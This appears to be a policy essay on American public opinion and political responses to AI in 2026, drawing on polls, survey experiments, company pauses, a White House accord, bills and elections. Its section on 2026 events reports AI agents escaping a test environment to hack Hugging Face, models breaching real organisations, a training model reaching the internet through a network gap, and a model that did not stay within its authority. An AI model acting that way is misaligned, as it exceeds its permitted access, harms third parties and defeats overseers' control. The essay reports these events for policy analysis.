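How much this matters for policy depends on what a politician needs to know. A member of Congress who fears losing her seat over AI alone can be reassured by Cygnal's 1%, unless she expects a race closer than that. Navigator's 21% is more useful for judging whether voters would welcome a bill, because Congress often legislates on crime and taxes when public demand is no higher. Politicians can also misjudge public opinion, as many in Washington seem to have done after Sputnik.

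WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports another Quinnipiac result, that nearly three-quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter limits on AI development. This shows which way voters lean but little about how much AI would affect their vote, because they compared two imaginary candidates who differed only on AI. Real candidates also differ on taxes and abortion, and usually in party.

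By September 2026, AI had caught up with climate change on Gallup's open question, with both at 1%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had chosen climate change as their comparison. Public support for action on AI can therefore match support for climate action while both issues stay near the bottom of the list. Climate policy has advanced in many countries without ever being most voters' first priority, but it was helped by permanent ministries, campaign groups and companies that profit from it, and AI safety has far fewer of these.

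### What people are afraid of

Fear of superintelligence is only part of the worry about AI, and usually not the largest part. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. The Pulse of NH reports that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% a high risk of greater economic inequality. Extinction had the lowest figure of these risks, at 33%, though that is still a large share for such an extreme outcome.

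Americans are also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), according to a Quinnipiac University poll that made them choose. These concerns could lead to different policies. A government worried about criminals and hostile states might restrict who can use the most capable models, while one worried about the models themselves would also have to restrict developers, including well-meaning ones.

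In October, Navigator asked people to pick their top two concerns about AI, and 44% picked its effect on safety and security. This option combined cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons with AI threatening humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people were worried about losing control of AI rather than about scams. Effects on the economy and effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn, each got 35%.

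Fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's survey of Americans' fears for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both ahead of climate change. Fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower, but within the top 25. Chapman ran the survey in the spring of 2026, before much of that year's debate about AI. Fear of corrupt officials came first, as it does every year, which may partly explain why so many people fear what AI could do to politics.

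Data centres, the one part of the AI industry that many people can see from their homes, are less popular than AI itself. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new ones in the United States and 72% opposed building one in their own community. According to Boudreau, the most common worries in Navigator's September poll were energy use and higher utility bills (44%) and water (38%).

Some of the opposition may still reflect wider unease about AI. At the Newsweek event, Buchanan described people in focus groups who called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would bring more surveillance. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School argued that broader anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres. Local voters had just backed limits on data centres in almost every ballot measure that proposed them. If Persily is right, those votes partly reflect concern about AI. But residents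 worried only about their electricity bills would be satisfied if they got a discount or if the data centre were built in the next county.

### Who worries most

Democrats worry more than Republicans on nearly every measure. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Fewer saw a high risk of extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). The gap was wider in the YouGov poll, where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

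Majorities of both parties nevertheless want more regulation of AI. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents supported it. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. WSHU reports that 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community.

This is less division than Grace feared when she compared AI with climate change, but it may not last. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and in the ABC poll 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. In October, 49% of respondents trusted neither party on AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% trusted the Republicans more. In April, trust in the two parties had been roughly equal. A party that took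 up AI safety could win over some of those who trust neither, but the party's opponents might then turn against AI safety.

Whether younger or older people view AI more negatively depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. But Boudreau reports that in Navigator's September poll, people under 55 were evenly divided on AI, while those aged 55 and over viewed it unfavourably by 56% to 36%. The two polls also group ages differently, and Navigator's younger group includes people in their early fifties. People can also like a tool and dislike its effects. Across all ages in the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

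Under-30s have more of their careers ahead of them, and many are trying to get the junior jobs that AI agents are closest to doing. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, said at the Newsweek event that younger union members in Michigan had told him they were worried about the careers they were just starting. Conversations like these make it plausible that job fears cause the age gap, though they cannot prove it.

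Women are much more negative about AI than men. In Navigator's October poll, 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 21% were more hopeful than anxious, while men split almost evenly, at 34% and 35%. The gap was wider among parents, with 46% of mothers and 29% of fathers more anxious than hopeful. People who felt uneasy about their own finances or the economy were also more anxious about AI than people who felt confident, which suggests that some of the anxiety about AI in polls reflects a more general insecurity.

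### Whether better AI caused the change

The salience of AI rose as AI improved, but the timing suggests that improvement was not the only cause. The share choosing AI in Navigator's list rose by four points in the eight months to August 2026, then by ten points in the next two. The monthly increase was ten times larger, and no published measure of AI ability accelerated that much that summer. Americans were hearing warnings about rogue AI agents at the time. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and candidates in the midterms were arguing about data centres. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a more capable system was one of several possible causes.

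These causes are also hard to separate in principle. Company leaders called for a slowdown partly because their systems had become more capable, and weaker agents could not have caused the incidents behind the warnings. Better AI may therefore have raised attention indirectly, through those warnings and incidents, even if few voters noticed the improvement themselves. That would still count towards the hopeful view as an effect of the near-human period, but a less dependable one, because it requires a prominent person to speak up or something to go visibly wrong.

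People do not follow these events closely, which limits how much any of them can explain changes in opinion. Navigator Research found that 83% of Americans were hearing news about AI, but 59% had heard little or nothing about Trump's September meeting with AI executives and the order he signed renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the executives who called for a slowdown, was unfamiliar to 83%. Many people seem to have got the impression that AI had become more important or more dangerous without learning who said so or why.

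Polls find that people who use AI often are less worried about it, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing AI at work made people afraid. In Navigator's October poll, 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of those who used AI rarely or never. Chapman also found less worry among heavy users. Familiarity may reassure people, as the argument about acclimation predicts, but it could equally be that people who already like AI choose to use it more. Either way, wider use has had only a small effect on national anxiety so far. The share using AI weekly rose by seven points between December and October, and even if use accounted for the whole 32-point gap, that rise would have lowered anxiety by only about two points.

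Each of these polls also questioned a new sample, so even a clear trend cannot show which individuals changed their minds. A rise from 7% to 21% could come from one group that became convinced and stayed convinced, or from a larger group who choose AI in some months but not in others, depending on the news. Politicians could rely on the first group at the next election, but the second might switch to another issue as soon as petrol prices rose. Public priorities can change within a few months. In Gallup's poll of 4–19 November, about 20% named the cost of living as the country's most important problem, up from 13% in September, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*.

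All of this evidence comes from the United States, where politics was unusually prominent in people's minds. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries an open question about their country's most important problem. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy came first worldwide. The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). AI would therefore have to displace everyday economic worries in most countries, much as it would in America.

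Concern about AI also differs greatly from country to country. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. People in all three countries could use much the same models, so the gap must come from something other than the models' ability, such as how secure people feel at work, how much they trust their regulators or what they hear about AI in the news.

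## Experiments on how people respond to news about AI

Experiments can isolate the effect of one piece of news because researchers choose at random who reads it. If people who read it then differ from those who didn't by more than chance would explain, the news caused the difference. The polls of 2026 cannot separate the effect of better AI from the effects of everything else Americans heard that year.

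### Being told that human-level AI is close

The hopeful view depends on people worrying more when they think much more capable AI is near. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and a control group got no date. Everyone then answered questions about their worry over job losses and their support for policies including a universal basic income, limits on automation and funding for retraining.

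The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three groups that read a forecast were, taken together, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. But earlier dates generally did not cause more worry than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable than a forecast for two years ahead. That result may be partly luck. If the four groups were equal in size, only effects of at least about a tenth of the typical spread in people's answers would stand out from chance, so the experiment could have missed small effects of the earlier dates.

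None of this changed support for the policies, even when Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups. Perhaps people who worried more did not think these policies would help, or worry rose too little to have a detectable effect on policy views. Either way, the experiment is evidence against the idea that telling people AI is imminent will by itself make them demand action.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, cite a series of studies in which Zhang changed people's factual beliefs about automation without changing their policy preferences. They also cite an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers. So people may respond to a threat from technology by wanting less of the technology, which questions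 about welfare would not detect. But Menon and Zhang also asked about limiting automation and found no effect on that either.

Information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about the likely effects of automation on the labour market, and their concern fell. The findings moved people's policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs, so a small average effect can hide larger changes in both directions. During a near-human period, people would hear frightening news about what AI can do and reassuring news about how many people still have jobs, and their effects on concern could partly cancel out.

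### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, growing attention to superintelligence could weaken a coalition built on concern about everyday problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract people in three experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

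The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both increases are about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

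The evidence on distraction was mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and people in it considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones whatever they had read. In the first experiment, the same headlines even made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

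Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the distraction effect is not consistent, which seems right for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, notes that their result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A legislative committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to divide them between dangers, whereas someone filling in a survey can give two dangers higher ratings at once.

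Fear of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they were looking for a message that works, so an independent replication would be useful. Their result is compatible with that of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make a catastrophe seem more possible without making anyone want to join a campaign.

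### From wanting action to signing a petition

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured policy demands and political action in the same experiment. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three versions of a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

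| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a concern | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 2.9 points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Up 5.5 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | Up 12.1 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to intervene, but did not make more people willing to sign a petition. The other two statements made people less willing to sign one. Most of that drop came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. They may have wanted to wait after hearing that the effects of AI were disputed. The statements did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so the extra demand for intervention probably came from concern about other workers.

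Even willingness to sign overstated what people would do. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company let the researchers put the link only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The effects of what people had read on their policy preferences were also no longer detectable when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later. If that sample was split evenly between the four groups, chance could have moved the difference between two groups by about five points either way. So the follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's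 government between the two surveys may also have changed what people wanted from politicians.

### Warnings, incidents and long arguments

A real incident may affect people more than a statement from an invented politician, which is easy to forget. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants used a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In the first round, the message cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

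For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The firm reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped treating future dangers as implausible. But the comparison was not randomised, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the result does not show how much the story itself mattered. Focus groups are also too small to represent the public. The result is still a good reason to run a proper experiment on incident reports.

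Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session, and many were horrified to learn of it. Even a persuasive incident can therefore have little effect on public opinion if few people hear about it. In the first round, participants supported the six policies Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. These included government tests of AI systems and a requirement that companies be able to shut a system down in a crisis. Support for safety rules may depend less on fear of superintelligence than campaigners assume.

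A long argument can also change minds, at least among people who come to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

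This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The audience was also already far more worried than the general public. Still, if newcomers are the easiest to persuade, a long near-human period could make persuasion harder over time, because fewer people would be hearing about AI risk for the first time.

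### Whether using AI makes people more afraid

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Watching these videos is closer to what people would experience in a near-human period than reading a paragraph about 2030.

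Using AI as an assistant can reassure people about it. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. They told a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and the other half not to. Those told to use it were seven to ten percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs, but were more supportive of government training for workers.

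The researchers assigned ChatGPT use at random, so this is much better evidence that use reduces worry than Navigator's finding that frequent users are less anxious. But all the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, and the experiment lasted only about half an hour. ChatGPT also helped them with a task they controlled, whereas an agent in 2026 might do the whole task while they watched.

Studies of workers' ordinary use of AI are correlational, and some suggest the opposite. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers who used AI in their jobs estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing their jobs to AI within two years, compared with 18% for those who did not. Among users, an extra ten hours of use a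 week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, after the researchers controlled for demographics and broad occupational group.

More fearful users were also more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people feel helped when AI drafts their text, but threatened when they see it do the technical core of their job. That would fit the British experiment, whose tasks all involved reading and writing. If so, using AI could reassure people early in a near-human period and frighten them later, as it takes over more of the work they consider their own.

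However, workers in threatened jobs may have more reason to use AI, and some may use it heavily because they already fear being left behind. Comparing people within a broad group such as computing occupations removes only part of this problem. Like the national polls, these surveys used a new sample each time.

A panel study can show whether individuals change, because it questions the same people repeatedly. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports that among 114 people, self-assessed dependence on AI rose over more than a year, while both positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. This might be acclimation, but the sample is small, and without a comparison group the study cannot show that using AI caused the change.

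### Why the effects may be larger or smaller outside a survey

Most of these experiments probably underestimate how strongly people would react to seeing a machine do their own work. Participants can easily doubt a paragraph about distant experts, and many had already heard similar claims. People in the control group may have spent a year reading about ChatGPT, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more paragraph. A null result therefore does not show that the earlier news had no effect.

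Effects on attitudes usually look larger when measured within minutes of reading than they do later, because people still have the text in mind and some guess what the researchers hope to find. But a single reading cannot show what happens when somebody hears similar news every week for a year. Repetition could keep worry alive or make people stop paying attention, and the two-month follow-up cannot show which, because participants saw the statements only once.

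No survey can reproduce a change that everybody sees at once, because participants answer alone, without hearing what their friends think or watching politicians respond. If a sudden incident alarmed most people at the same time, they could reinforce one another's concern, in which case experiments would underestimate the reaction. During a gradual change, people might see that their colleagues were calm, like the groups in the smoke-filled room experiment, and experiments would overestimate the reaction.

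## What governments, companies and voters did in 2026

Nobody can run a randomised experiment on a cyberattack or a national election, so this section relies on the record of 2026. For each response, it helps to know what triggered it, whether anybody can enforce it, whether it affects how companies develop their most advanced models, and how long it took. The trigger could be a new level of AI ability, an incident or a local cost such as a higher electricity bill. Quick, binding responses to a new level of ability would support the hopeful view most strongly.

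### Before the July attack

In the first half of the year, restraints on AI mostly weakened. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In 2026 the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced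 that act in May with a version that, according to the privacy group EPIC, removed many of its safety and testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

AI's abilities were rising quickly in these months, so if ability alone prompted restraint, we should have seen some. There is one good example of such restraint. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a later post in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of its lead by doing so. The delay came before the July attack, so it cannot have been a reaction to it. But it did not bind anyone else, and few people outside the company could tell how much of its lead it had lost.

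### The companies pause some of their training

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded a week later that its agents were probably responsible. METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the level of hacking ability classed as Critical under OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

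At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later it announced that it had suspended some evaluations and riskier kinds of training. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly, though he expected progress to seem fast even then. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI had started helping to build its successors and agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought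 an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the companies were following their own safety practices. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI promised to let evaluators in too.

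Eight days after the essay, a model in training at OpenAI got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause was the company's second in three months and links it to earlier incidents involving government websites. OpenAI has since cut its frontier models' training environments off from the live internet and built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

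At the end of September, news reports revealed that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. The company released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, only 50 days after the reports.

### Anthropic's November delay

Amodei wrote on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would make up some of the lost time.

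Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the six-week pause in pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his argument that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months, though, six weeks is about a third of a doubling, and OpenAI's 11-day stop in September was less than a tenth.

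Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can learn much from the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original start date and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had also listed its shares on 19 November and kept selling new models throughout, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. But Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay for publicity, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

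thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a different complaint. Anthropic hopes that competitors will copy its good practices, but it has to stay near the front of the race for them to notice, and that encourages them to race as well. If its practices are still far from adequate, as thezvi believes, the faster race is a high price for spreading them.

Amodei wrote that voluntary steps were insufficient and proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could block a release. Amodei also wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with exemptions for safety work. Hours after Amodei's essay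 appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

By then, people inside both companies were discussing stronger measures. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with these discussions. They described unreleased models that were better at mathematics and AI research than any model on sale, but harder to control. The options included keeping future models inside the laboratories, which might protect the public from misuse but would also hide the most capable systems from voters.

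### The White House accord and the talks with China

President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto reports that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This charge had some basis, because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Both reactions fit the racing game described earlier.

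During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. They had resumed official talks on AI in May, before the July attack, after a gap of about two years. The channel could help prevent one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

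On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The one-page accord has four parts: internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

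The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the only legal instrument Trump signed that day, the order renaming AI in federal usage.

Trump followed the accord by announcing a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120-day period began when the force started work in mid-October, it ends in mid-February. The force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who can investigate companies, so companies may find its voluntary requests hard to refuse.

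On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and set minimum internal standards by 31 January. The controls are supposed to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase closely describes what OpenAI's agents did in July, which suggests that the incidents shaped the accord more than any benchmark score did.

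### What Congress and the states did

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan congressional plan published on 4 June, five weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). They would have to report incidents, accept independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend work that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

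In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were ready by late July, but the politics was not. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate but no quick route to a law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the speaker to postpone a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than the FRONTIER Act, introducing a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it. By early December, Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law.

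The November election changed the FRONTIER Act more quickly than the July attack had. The original bill would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won control of both chambers, Trahan published an outline that would leave any stronger state law in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version also adds audits for AI systems that help build new models, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

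Democrats will control Congress with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but they will still need Republican support for most bills, which take 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Concern about electricity costs might attract broad support in the Senate. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to continue debate on a bill that would change the rules for federal permits and protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. Because the vote was procedural and the bill had something for both industry and its critics, the result is weak evidence of how senators would vote on limits to model training.

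Chip exports are the other issue with support in both parties. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lawmakers were also trying to add permanent export bans to the annual defence bill, after revelations about the head of Nvidia and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. These measures are binding and affect the development of advanced AI, but they restrain China's developers and are motivated by competition.

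The states already had binding rules for American developers and had started work on them well before the summer. A California law in force since January requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after legislators passed it. As introduced, two other California bills from 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models (SB 813) and set up a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). Illinois legislators also had a bill, SB 315.

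These bills cannot have been a response to the events of 2026, although those events may have helped some of them advance. States had already considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131 of them into law, according to the trade group CCIA. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argues that states act because Congress has not. He had to withdraw his own bill on safety plans and incident reports this year and will try again next session. He opposes any federal law that would stop states from acting for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

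### How people voted

Voters decided 41 local contests over data centres on 3 November, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement. Persily found little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

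The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation of AI, thinks people are reading too much into this. It points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. If Cato and Mills are counting the same measures, only six passed outside Ohio. Some of the restrictions were bans, while others only changed zoning or required an extra approval. Cato sees them as local decisions about land that give Congress no reason to impose a national ban. It also notes that few voters called AI their most important issue, and expects a divided government to block most federal legislation.

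Cato has a political interest in this conclusion, but its argument about the measures is sound. A town that rejects a data centre does not slow AI development if the company builds it elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. The argument explains the whole election less well, because candidates also campaigned on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who called AI the most important issue and wants to ban superintelligence, won a Senate seat in Michigan. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and William Lawrence, who wants a pause in development, won House seats. They may have won for reasons other than AI, since 2026 was a very good year for Democrats of all kinds.

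The same problem affects any lesson from the industry's campaign spending. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light rules that override state laws. Public First, which has substantial support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

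Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans backed by Leading the Future or its rival network, Public First, lost the closest races, as one would expect in a Democratic landslide. The two networks opposed each other most clearly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

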